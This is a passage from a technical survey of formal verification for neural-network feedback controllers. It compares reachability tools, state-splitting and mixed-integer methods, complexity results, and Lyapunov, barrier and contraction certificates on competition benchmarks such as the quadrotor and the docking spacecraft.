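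CORA's proof for starting ranges cut to 40% of their original width took 227 seconds and covers only 2.6% of the original volume. This result would be expected if the full set were above a threshold and the reduced set below it, but a smaller set would also be easier to verify without any threshold. If every width scaled with the initial set, the final ranges would also be 40% as wide, which alone might be enough to fit them within 0.001.

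### The docking spacecraft

The docking benchmark has only 40 control steps, so their number can't be the main obstacle. Its specification limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to this nonlinear condition, the only one of its kind in the competition. They consider the plant and the controller relatively simple.

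CORA's simulated trajectories looked stable, but its computed set exploded. The over-approximation probably entered when CORA enclosed the controller's actions or simplified its sets, and then grew through the feedback. The plant is an unlikely source, since its equations are linear and a zonotope can pass through a linear map without error. The specification can't have caused the growth, because a reachability tool computes the set before comparing it with the specification.

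JuliaReach's result is harder to interpret because halving the range of starting velocities made the property much easier to prove. The proof for the halved range is consistent with a threshold and shows that the tool can handle the nonlinear condition.

The speed limit is lowest at the closest starting point, where both position coordinates are 70. The distance there is 99.0, and the limit is 0.403. The highest starting speed is √(0.28² + 0.28²) = 0.396, which leaves a margin of 0.007. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, so an extra push of 0.1 newtons in the direction of travel would eliminate this margin within the first second. A verifier that can't rule out such a push will fail almost immediately, even if its set never grows out of control. Halving the starting velocities lowers the highest speed to 0.198 and raises the margin to 0.205, about 28 times as large.

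JuliaReach may therefore have failed because its set was too wide, the margin was too small, or both. A run with the full initial set and a looser speed limit would help separate these explanations, but Sasaki and colleagues don't report one. The nonlinearity may still be why other tools were not tried, since CROWN-Reach and immrax have no docking result in the competition. CLIPPER, CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax all failed to verify a version with a simplified plant when Akinwande and colleagues tested them on it.

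## Why splitting into cases costs more in a loop

A closed-loop proof that fails on one starting set can succeed on a smaller one, and a verifier can make any set smaller by splitting it. Branch-and-bound uses the same idea for open-loop queries, and it works on image classifiers with millions of neurons, far more than an unrolled loop has. One could therefore object that the loop is only a deeper network, and that a good open-loop verifier should be able to reach an answer by splitting.

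### The size of an unrolled loop

The navigation robot's controller has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Unrolling 30 control steps takes 30 copies of it, which makes a graph with 3,840 hidden neurons in 60 hidden layers. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) uses the same count for networks that feed their outputs back into themselves, with N neurons running for T steps unfolding into a circuit of size NT. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, roughly 3,500 times as many as the unrolled controller.

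The extra depth doesn't require much arithmetic either. A full set of CROWN bounds for 60 layers takes about 1,800 layer-by-layer steps, but each step multiplies only 64-by-64 matrices. The total is roughly a billion multiplications, while VGG-16 needs about 15 billion to classify one image.

The objection is right about size, but unrolling stopped early when Cai, Fan and Bak tried it in 2025 on an emergency braking system, in an experiment that Akinwande and colleagues describe. The system's state consists of the car's speed and its distance to a stopped obstacle. An image generator produces the camera image from the distance and four random numbers that change at every control step, and a controller computes the braking force from the image and the speed. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations per cell to look for collisions. They then tried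 to prove that the cells with no collisions were safe by unrolling several control steps into one network and checking it with α,β-CROWN.

More steps gave more proofs, but the analysis could handle at most three steps, or 0.15 seconds of driving. That left 3,868 cells with neither a proof nor a collision. The network is large, and each step adds another copy of it and four more inputs. The plant's equations can't be what limits the number of steps, because they are linear here.

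Akinwande and colleagues later settled 1,116 of these cells with their tool CLIPPER. One of their three methods needed no analysis of the network, because drag alone stops some cars in time even if the controller never brakes.

### What changes between the copies

In an image query, the user chooses the input set, and it is usually so narrow that most neurons stay on one side of zero. In a loop, the user chooses the set only for the first copy of the controller, and later copies receive whatever range of states the earlier steps produce. The robot starts with a fixed heading and speed, but both vary from the first action onwards, and it has to move about three units to reach the goal.

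Looseness in the early copies can also make the tool treat neurons as unstable when they are stable in the real system. In the earlier example, the loop halves x at every step, but the tool's computed set grows by 30% per step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and the controller contains the neuron ReLU(x − 2). No real trajectory ever activates this neuron. But the computed range reaches 1.3 after one step, 1.69 after two and 2.2 after three, so the neuron is unstable in 27 of the 30 copies. Each time the tool splits on one of these 27, it creates a case that contains no real trajectory but that it still has to prove empty or harmless.

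Splitting also helps less with a plant than with a ReLU. A ReLU has two straight pieces, so one split at zero makes it exact. A curved function has none, so splitting reduces the error but never removes it. The cruise-control benchmark includes such a function, air drag, which grows with the square of the speed. If x varies over a range of width w, the closest pair of parallel lines enclosing x² leaves a vertical gap of w²/4. Halving the range cuts the gap to a quarter, and dividing it into ten equal pieces cuts the gap to a hundredth.

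On a ReLU network, branch-and-bound always finishes eventually because there are only finitely many neurons to split. With a plant that has curved dynamics, it can finish a proof only if the property holds with some margin. The same applies to the controllers with sigmoid or tanh activations in the attitude-control, quadrotor and docking benchmarks.

### Cutting up the state space

The most direct way to split a closed-loop problem is to cut the range of each state variable into pieces. Cutting n variables into k pieces each gives kⁿ boxes:

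| State variables | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (navigation robot) | 16 | 256 | 10,000 |
| 6 (attitude control) | 64 | 4,096 | 1 million |
| 12 (quadrotor) | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 10¹² |

When a tool splits the set of states into boxes, it has to follow every box through all the remaining control steps. Open-loop verifiers avoid creating so many boxes on images by splitting neurons instead, but splitting neurons is a poor substitute when most of the error comes from the plant.

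Developers keep the number of boxes down by cutting only the variables that matter. The splits that Sasaki and colleagues report for the 2026 competition are very uneven:

| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces per state variable | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 12 | 2.9 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4, 4, 3, 5 | 240 | 66 |
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 3, 4 | 12 | 4 |
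| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 3, 1, 7, 1 | 21 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | CROWN-Reach | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 225 | 67 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | JuliaReach | 2, 2, 3, 6 | 72 | 825 |

On the unicycle, JuliaReach needed the most cuts in the heading, even though the heading's starting range is only 0.01 wide. The width of a range is a poor guide to where a cut will help. A small difference in heading changes where the vehicle is ten seconds later, and the trajectories enter the target set only at the last moment.

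Using fewer boxes doesn't always mean less work. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach used a third as many boxes as CROWN-Reach but spent over 11 seconds on each because it ran with a very fine error tolerance. CROWN-Reach averaged 0.3 seconds per box, partly because it processed them in parallel.

### The quadrotor

Splitting took the most computation on the quadrotor benchmark. Six of the quadrotor's 12 state variables, three for position and three for velocity, each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the rest start at zero. After about five seconds, the altitude must have settled between 0.94 and 1.06.

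CROWN-Reach cut the three position ranges into eight pieces each and one velocity range into two, making 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes. Cutting all six ranges into eight pieces would have made 262,144. The tool still had to compute 50 control steps for each of the 1,024 boxes, or 51,200 in total, and the proof took 3,466 seconds with parallel processing.

The position coordinates don't appear on the right-hand side of the quadrotor's equations of motion. They affect the rest of the state only through the controller, which reads all 12 variables. Nearly all of CROWN-Reach's cuts were therefore on variables whose direct effect is on the network's bounds. The controller has only 192 hidden neurons, but its output varies enough over the full starting set to make verification difficult.

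CORA proved the same specification in 33 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues mention splitting for CORA's proof of the conventionally trained navigation controller, but not for this run. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can represent curved relationships between states and actions, which CROWN-Reach has to cover with an error interval. This plausibly explains the difference in speed, but no experiment isolates its effect.

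JuliaReach completed a proof only after its developers shrank all six starting ranges to between −0.004 and 0.004, a hundredth of their original width. That proof took about 10 seconds. Covering the original set would take 100⁶, or 10¹², boxes of this size. At 10 seconds each, checking them one after another would take over 300,000 years. Somewhat larger boxes might also have worked, since Sasaki and colleagues don't say that this was the largest size that did. But even with boxes ten times as wide, there would be a million to check, which would take nearly four months at the same 10 seconds each.

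### Neuron phases across the copies

A verifier can fix each unstable ReLU to one of its two phases, active or inactive, instead of cutting up the state. Suppose 10 of the robot's 128 hidden neurons are unstable in each control step. A single step then has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of phases, and the unrolled loop, with 300 unstable neurons, has at most 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A tool can avoid this multiplication by merging the cases after each step. It resolves up to 1,024 cases, encloses all the resulting states in one set, and starts the next step from that set. Thirty steps then involve at most 30,720 cases. But merging discards the information that made the separate cases precise, and the merged set brings back the wrapping effect. If the tool keeps the cases separate, each one can split again at the next step.

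Neither limit is an estimate of how many cases a real run needs. Most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations cannot occur, because all 30 copies respond to one trajectory from one starting state. A tool can discard large groups of these combinations at once, but only if its bounds stay tight across many steps, which is difficult in an unrolled loop.

### Mixed-integer encodings

Some tools give the unrolled loop, with all its cases, to a general-purpose solver. They write it as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron y = ReLU(z) with z between l and u, one such variable a is enough:

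y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The encoding is exact, and the solver runs its own branch-and-bound over the 0–1 variables.

The plant's nonlinear functions can't be written as linear inequalities, so the tools first have to replace them. *OVERT* (2021) encloses each one between two piecewise-linear functions, using additional 0–1 variables to choose the piece. These bounds allow every behavior of the original discrete-time system, so if the solver finds no violation, the original system has none either. A violation it finds may come from the approximation.

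Unrolling all the steps at once gives precise results but produces large programs. OVERT therefore alternates between computing an explicit set of states and keeping several steps in symbolic form. The OVERT paper states that the method's explicit dependence on the number of state variables is at most linear, so it avoids the kⁿ boxes. However, the solver may still have to explore exponentially many combinations of the 0–1 variables.

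OVERT encloses only functions of one variable, so it has to break a term such as v cos θ into simpler parts. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) introduces a successor, OvertPoly, which encloses functions of several variables directly. It places a grid over the function's inputs, calculates a lower and an upper height at every grid point, and joins the heights with flat pieces. A finer grid gives a tighter enclosure but more pieces for the solver to choose from.

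In the Euler-version tests by Akinwande and colleagues, CORA took 13 seconds on the unicycle, OvertPoly took 3,941, and OVERTVerify, the program that implements OVERT, took 16,348. The controller has 500 neurons and runs for 50 steps, so its unrolled graph contains 25,000 neurons, although stable ones don't need a 0–1 variable. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reports better overall performance than CORA on its own benchmarks, but in the later tests CORA was faster on three of the four problems that OvertPoly could handle.

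Neither MILP tool supported the other eight of the 12 test problems. Seven have controllers with sigmoid or tanh functions, which the encodings can't represent. The eighth, the airplane, has a pure ReLU controller, but with 12 state variables and six control signals, its encoding became too large for both tools.

### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps the grid-based enclosures but replaces the MILP solver with bound propagation. Each enclosure becomes a node in the same computation graph as the controller's neurons, so the tool can pass linear bounds through the plant and the network together on a GPU.

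A bound-propagation node needs one straight lower bound and one straight upper bound, but the enclosure consists of many flat pieces. For the lower bound, CLIPPER chooses a slope and shifts the line until it lies below every lower height on the grid. It builds the upper bound the same way, with a line above every upper height. The bounds are valid for any slope, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

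Splitting improves such bounds for the function x² between −1 and 1, for example. With grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the upper heights can be 1, 0 and 1, and the lower heights 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. Two horizontal lines around the whole enclosure must lie at −0.25 and 1, which leaves a gap of 1.25. After a split at zero, the lines x − 0.25 and x enclose the right half with a gap of 0.25, and the left half is its mirror image.

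Using one node for a whole term also saves time. On the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues found that breaking each term into sines, cosines and products took 88 seconds instead of 12, though the reachable set at step 15 had about a third of the volume.

CLIPPER can split neurons, or split states at any step. It chooses a split by using the gradient of the final bound to estimate how much each option would help. If the set becomes too wide at step 15, for example, CLIPPER can split it there instead of splitting the initial set, whose pieces might not stay small. Each new piece then needs new ranges for all the later steps. CLIPPER calculates these by restarting from that piece, and can use symbolic bounds to keep the links between steps.

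To measure the benefit of these intermediate splits, Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER with and without them until it had produced 96 pieces:

| Benchmark | Where CLIPPER could split | Seconds | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Initial set only | 86 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | Any step | 108 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Initial set only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Any step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

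Splitting at any step made the final box's volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15% to 25% longer. Spread over four or six dimensions, that reduction makes each side of the box only about 8% shorter. The test covers only two benchmarks.

CLIPPER could split neurons, which is the main method for verifying image classifiers, but it never did so on any of the competition's systems. Most of the error came from the plant, so cutting a state always had a larger expected improvement.

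Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on 12 problems from the 2025 closed-loop competition. They count a problem as solved if the tool proves the specification or, where the specification is false, finishes computing the reachable sets:

| Tool | Solved | Specifications proved | Sets computed for false specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 | 4 |
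| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 | 1 |

CLIPPER proved one more problem than CORA. The extra problem was attitude control, and CORA can prove the original form of that problem. Every tool in the test, including CLIPPER, failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

All these results are for the discrete-time Euler versions. In the 2026 competition, which used the original equations, CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved or refuted 11 of the same 12 specifications, including the quadrotor's. Akinwande and colleagues warn that performance in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. CLIPPER advances discrete-time verification, but it hasn't yet proved anything on these benchmarks that older tools couldn't prove for the original systems.

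### Worst-case complexity

Complexity theory offers a more general explanation for why loops are hard, but the results depend heavily on their conditions. The simplest case is a fixed number of discrete steps with a linear or piecewise-linear plant. This problem is at least as hard as an open-loop query, because a single step is an open-loop query when the plant only copies the controller's output into the state. Open-loop queries are NP-hard, so this problem is too, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time on some instances. But the unrolled loop is itself a ReLU network whose size grows in proportion to the number of steps. For these plants, the loop is therefore in the same complexity class as the network alone, so NP-hardness can't explain why one scales further than the other.

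*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that if the plant is nonlinear, the safety problem is undecidable even over a limited time, whatever the controller. This means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. In the hard instances, no approximation is fine enough to separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones. A system with a clear safety margin doesn't have this problem.

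For a network alone with smooth activation functions, *Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability is decidable if the network has one hidden layer. It shows the same for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about the exponential function, is true.

Without a time limit, reachability is undecidable even for very simple plants. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, and that 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal one. As a result, no algorithm can always determine whether a given neuron will ever output zero. Schilling and Zimmermann proved undecidability using a network with only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and also gave a construction with one wide hidden layer. Their proof uses a single starting state, so the undecidability does not come from wide initial sets or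 from splitting.

These constructions also need unlimited precision or range. Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of symbols in the base-4 digits of one number, so the fiftieth symbol changes that number by about 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 26 base-4 digits. In Schilling and Zimmermann's proof, the state contains two counters that can grow without limit. A drone has limited sensor precision and a limited flight range.

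Stability, the requirement that the state always settles at a fixed point, can be hard with just one neuron. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, studied systems of the form

x⁺ = (A₀ + v(c·x)A₁)x,

where A₀ and A₁ are matrices and v is a single nonlinear function, such as a sigmoid neuron. They proved that deciding stability is NP-hard. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, cite this result to show how difficult even a one-neuron controller can be.

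The difficulty comes from the matrices, which encode a logic puzzle. Encoding a puzzle with 20 variables and 80 clauses would require 1,723 state variables, compared with at most 12 in the closed-loop competition. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a system that switches between linear rules can reach every state. That result concerns systems with a control input that may take any value, so it doesn't apply directly to a loop with a fixed controller.

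Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that stability from every starting state is undecidable for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. The same paper presents a method that certified examples with up to 50 state variables and networks with several hundred neurons. These results are compatible because an undecidable problem can still have many instances that are easy to solve. Special structure can also help. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) gives polynomial-time methods for linear plants with one type of ReLU controller.

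Worst-case results are also a poor guide to which instances will be hard. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, plant and horizon, so any limit based on those is the same for both, but CORA needed recursive splitting for only one.

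## Replacing time steps with a one-step stability or safety condition

Reachability tools follow a system forward in time, and their errors accumulate along the way. An older method from control theory avoids this by using a certificate, a function of the state whose change over a single step determines what happens at every later time. Verifying a closed-loop property then becomes one open-loop query. If repeated time steps were the only reason closed-loop verification handles smaller networks, certificates should let it handle networks as large as open-loop verification can.

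### How one step covers all later time

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If each control step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction, the state must approach the target.

The loop x⁺ = 0.5x from the earlier examples has the Lyapunov function V = x². One step gives

V(0.5x) = 0.25x² = 0.25V(x).

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, so V is at most 1. After one step, V is at most 0.25 and the state is still in the region where the calculation holds, so the same calculation applies to every later step. V is therefore at most 0.25ᵗ after t steps, even though the calculation is for a single step.

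The fixed fraction also limits how long V takes to shrink. If every step removes at least 10% of V, V falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 44 steps.

A barrier function h is used to prove that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches a target. The function is zero or positive inside a chosen set and negative outside. The proof must show that the set contains no unsafe state and that no step leads out of it. A system that starts in the set therefore stays there forever.

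Crude bounds can be enough for a one-step proof. In the earlier version of the example, the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the controller sets u = −0.7x. A tool that passed only the range of u to the plant computed a set that grew 613-fold in 10 steps. Suppose the same tool checks the one-step condition for x between 0.9 and 1. It computes that 1.2x lies between 1.08 and 1.2 and u between −0.7 and −0.63, so the next state lies between 0.38 and 0.57. V is then at most 0.33, which is below 0.81, its lowest value on the starting interval. The computed interval is nearly four times as wide as the true one, but the error does not compound because no later calculation starts from that interval.

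### Writing the condition as a query

The computation graph for a Lyapunov condition contains one copy of the controller, one copy of the plant and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. Unrolling the competition's cart-pole would take 500 copies of the controller.

The region needs some care. A Lyapunov proof covers a set of the form V(x) < ρ, which usually has a curved boundary, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Requiring V to decrease throughout a box B would often fail near the corners, even for a good certificate. Li and colleagues instead ask the verifier to show that every x in B satisfies

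V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

Here g is the closed-loop map and κ is the fraction of V that each step must remove. States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass automatically because the proof doesn't cover them. The last part rules out steps that leave the box and land where V is small but the condition is unchecked. If the query succeeds, the states in B with V(x) < ρ form a certified region of attraction, meaning every trajectory that starts there converges to the target.

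For a plant described by a differential equation, the condition can use the rate at which V changes, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)). This uses the plant's equations directly, so the tool doesn't have to enclose their solutions, but it does have to bound the gradient of V, which α,β-CROWN does by adding the gradient calculation to the graph. The proof assumes continuous feedback, as immrax does. The discrete-time version allows the action to be held between control steps but needs a formula for the next state. If there is no exact formula, the tool still has to enclose the plant's motion over one control step or use an approximation.

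Li and colleagues also extend the condition to disturbances such as wind. The disturbance becomes an extra input to the query, and the condition allows V to rise by a limited amount at each step. The proof then shows that the system stays in the region despite the disturbance, but not that it reaches the target exactly.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

Someone has to find V before a verifier can check it, usually by training V and the controller together as neural networks. In 2024, Lujie Yang and colleagues did this by repeatedly searching for counterexamples (states that violate the condition) and training the networks to correct them. They then checked the finished networks with α,β-CROWN, which took 1.1 hours for a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, and 8.9 hours for a version whose controller estimates the state from sensor readings.

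Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, argue that these checks are slow because training on individual states does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. Their method, CT-BaB, trains on boxes instead:

1. It divides the region into boxes and computes a guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each.
2. It adjusts the controller and V to lower these bounds, and also searches each box for actual counterexamples.
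3. After each pass, it splits every box that still has no proof, choosing the state variable whose split reduces the training loss most.
4. When training ends, it hands the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the remaining unproved ones further.

The training loss needs a separate term that rewards a large region of attraction. Otherwise, training could succeed by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, and the proof would cover almost no states.

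The table gives results for some of the systems Shi and colleagues tested. PVTOL is another model of a drone in a vertical plane. The last two columns refer to CT-BaB. The share of the box is the volume of the certified region divided by the volume of B.

| System | Inputs | Check after Yang's training | Check after CT-BaB | Share of box certified | Cases examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% | 12 |
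| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% | 60,079 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 8% | 17,940 |
| PVTOL | 6 | – | 16 s | 0.9% | 41 million |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.0% | 154 million |
| 2D quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% | 2.7 billion |

The certified regions also grew. The region for the 2D quadrotor has 16 times the volume of the one from Yang's training, and the region for the estimated-state version has 164 times the volume. These regions have six and eight dimensions, respectively, so on average they are about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

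Some of the time saved comes from reusing the training boxes. Without them, the 2D quadrotor check took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the estimated-state version did not finish within 12 hours. Training took 1.5 hours for the first and 2 hours for the second. Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup from certified training over counterexample training, with the check on a 2D quadrotor running five times faster, but they don't specify the setting.

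The low percentages for the larger systems are partly due to geometry. In six dimensions, even an ellipsoid that touches every face of a box fills only 8% of it. An ellipsoid with 1% of the box's volume still reaches about 70% of the way to each face.

No tool in the 2026 closed-loop competition proved the cart-pole specification for the full initial set. CT-BaB's version took less than three seconds to check, and the result holds for any number of steps. But its problem was easier in some ways, because Shi and colleagues trained their own controller to be verifiable, used a discrete-time plant, and had to prove convergence rather than arrival within 0.001 of the target by a deadline.

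### Clip-and-Verify

The α,β-CROWN team later reduced the number of cases with Clip-and-Verify, which more than halved the running time on neural Lyapunov functions. When a linear bound does not prove the property over a whole box, ordinary branch-and-bound discards it, but Clip-and-Verify keeps it because it may still prove the property in part of the box.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the tool has shown F(x) ≥ x − 0.2. This proves F(x) > 0 wherever x is above 0.2, so only the interval from 0 to 0.2 remains. Splitting in half and discarding the proved half would leave 0 to 0.5. The narrower interval also gives tighter bounds on every neuron and plant function in the graph. With several state variables, a linear bound often cuts off only a corner of the box, so the reduction can be smaller.

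Kaulen and colleagues report the team's statement that the technique works both when the tool splits neurons and when it splits inputs. Halving the work is useful, but it is equivalent to splitting the range of one state variable in half one fewer time. Adding a state variable can multiply the work by far more than two.

### Control certificates in VNN-COMP

Two benchmarks in the 2026 open-loop competition consist of certificate conditions. They have some of the smallest networks in the competition.

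LSNC-ReLU comes from the α,β-CROWN team, which trained the controller and Lyapunov function V with CT-BaB. To avoid sines and cosines, the team replaced the equations of a 2D quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and covers the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error. Each of the 80 queries concerns a random ring of states where V lies between two values. Ladner and colleagues list the network with 275 parameters and six inputs.

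α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of these queries and refuted the other 12. No other tool proved any. PyRAT, which proved 15 of the 18 queries on VGG-16, found only eight counterexamples here, although VGG-16 has about 500,000 times as many parameters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the average time limit was about 27 seconds per query for LSNC-ReLU and 20 minutes for VGG-16. PyRAT's settings may also have suited image classifiers better. Still, a very small parameter count clearly doesn't make a certificate query easy.

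The other benchmark, cersyve, tests safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and each one contains the controller, the plant and the safety constraints. The verifier must show that, for every state in a bounded region, the certificate excludes unsafe states and no step leaves the certified set.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each decided all 12 queries, with six proofs and six counterexamples. CORA and PyRAT missed one proof each. SuperSimple, which never splits, found all six counterexamples but proved nothing. The even split may reflect the benchmark's design, which pairs a pre-trained certificate with a fine-tuned one for each task. Ladner and colleagues don't break down the results this way, however, and their description mentions nine tasks, which would give 18 networks instead of the 12 in their statistics.

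A third benchmark, new in 2026, covers nonlinear adaptive cruise control with one network and 50 queries. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved 32 and refuted 17. The benchmark's proposers had not described it when Ladner and colleagues wrote their report, so it is unclear whether the queries check a certificate or some other property of the controller.

The cruise-control results include 51 verdicts on 50 queries (34 proofs and 17 counterexamples), so at least one query must have received both. The competition's rules allow this when a counterexample comes within 0.0001 of violating the property without violating it. Such a counterexample earns full points but does not count against another tool's proof. One query therefore probably has almost no margin.

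### Why the networks are still small

Removing the time steps eliminates the wrapping effect and the growth of errors from step to step. Yet the certificate networks are no larger than the controllers in the closed-loop competition, and many are smaller. The remaining difficulties all occur within a single step.

The most important difference is the size of the input set. An image query usually covers a small neighbourhood of one picture, but a certificate has to hold throughout the region where the system will operate. The pendulum's box runs from −12 to 12 in both variables, so the angle covers nearly four full turns. The 2D quadrotor's box includes every possible tilt. Over that range, a sine takes every value from −1 to 1, and many neurons can switch.

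The verifier deals with this by cutting the region into small boxes. The 2D quadrotor has six state variables, and cutting each into 23 pieces would give roughly its 154 million cases. The quadrotor in the closed-loop competition has 12 state variables, and cutting each equally finely would give about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ boxes. Checking them at the speed of the smaller check, about three million cases per second, would take some 240 years. Real tools split unevenly, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that even with a one-step condition, verification can take far longer as the number of state variables grows.

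Shi and colleagues suggest that training in higher dimensions could also split neurons, as image verifiers do, but they have not tried it. All their systems have few state variables, a limitation they describe as common in work on Lyapunov stability.

#### The margin near the target

A loose bound can settle an image query that has a large margin, but the margin of a Lyapunov condition is always zero at the target, where V cannot decrease further. In the example x⁺ = 0.5x, one step lowers V by 0.75x², which is 0.75 at x = 1 but only 0.000075 at x = 0.01.

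The crude method from the earlier example can prove the condition on an interval from a to b if b is less than about 1.41 times a, so fourteen intervals are enough to cover everything from 0.01 to 1. But it always fails on an interval that starts at zero, however short, because the computed next state can be as large as 1.2b while V at the current state can be zero. Splitting the interval in half doesn't help, because the half that starts at zero fails for the same reason.

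Tools therefore weaken the condition slightly around the target. One option is to leave out a small neighbourhood and prove only that trajectories enter it. Another is a small tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, each step must remove 10% of V, but the check allows an excess of up to 0.000001. V then satisfies

V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001,

so it settles at or below 0.00001, the point where the allowed excess balances the 10% loss. For V = x², this means that x ends up within about 0.003 of the target. The proof no longer shows exact convergence, but for a physical system the difference may be negligible.

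#### The plant and the search for a certificate

Even a one-step graph contains the plant's equations, and most include products, sines or other curved functions that splitting never makes exact. V also appears twice, before and after the step, so the dependency problem returns. A verifier that treats the two values as independent may compare the highest possible V after the step with the lowest possible V before it, although the two belong to different states. LSNC-ReLU avoids the curved functions by changing the plant, which makes the query easier but weakens the proof's guarantee for the real system.

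Finding the certificate also limits the size of the networks. CT-BaB started its 2D quadrotor training with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million. It has to bound the networks on these boxes repeatedly as their weights change, so larger networks would make every pass slower. Training for a larger region of attraction is also harder.

Shi and colleagues used the same simple feedforward architectures as Yang's team so that they could compare the methods directly. Their results show how the required computation grows with the number of inputs, but they did not test the effect of adding neurons while keeping the system fixed, so none of this shows that larger certificate networks would fail.

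### Contraction

A contraction condition shows that any two trajectories approach each other, whereas a Lyapunov function describes how trajectories approach one target. Contraction is useful when the target moves or its exact location is unknown, and it implies that small disturbances have limited effects. The certificate is a matrix M(x) that defines distance near each state. In discrete time, the proof must show that every step shrinks this distance between neighbouring states by a fixed factor.

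Li and colleagues turn this into a query with two inputs, the state x and a small displacement δ to a neighbouring state. That doubles the number of input variables, so a 2D quadrotor would need 12 instead of six. The verifier must also prove beforehand that trajectories never leave the region, for example with a Lyapunov function.

A continuous-time method avoids the extra inputs by using derivatives. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) divides the region into boxes and uses interval bounds on the controller, the plant, M and their derivatives. For each box, these bounds give a single matrix G of worst-case values. If the largest eigenvalue of G is zero or negative, the contraction condition holds throughout the box, so the tool can check a box with one eigenvalue calculation and no further branching.

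This is fast but can reject valid certificates. To build G, the method replaces each off-diagonal entry with that entry's largest absolute value, which discards the signs. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with −1 in every position has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0, so it meets the condition. Changing its six off-diagonal entries to +1 raises the largest eigenvalue to 1, and the test fails.

Davydov demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables. Changing the sign of the off-diagonal entries of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix doesn't change its eigenvalues, so this loss can't occur in that example. The experiment shows that the method can train and verify a contracting controller, but it gives little evidence of how the test performs in higher dimensions. The number of boxes still rises with the number of state variables.

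### What a failed certificate means

Critics can object that certificates don't directly test whether a controller is stable. A particular V can fail even when the controller is stable, so a failed check is inconclusive.

The first part of the objection is correct. The earlier system turns its state by 45 degrees and shrinks all distances by 20% at every step. V = x² + y² proves that this system is stable, because each step leaves V at 64% of its previous value. V = x² + 9y² fails to prove it, because from the point (1, 0) the state moves to about (0.57, −0.57), and V rises from 1 to 3.2. This violation is real, but it comes from the choice of certificate, since the system is stable. Similarly, the 12 refuted queries in LSNC-ReLU show that V fails to meet its condition at certain states, but they don't prove that the controller would crash the quadrotor.

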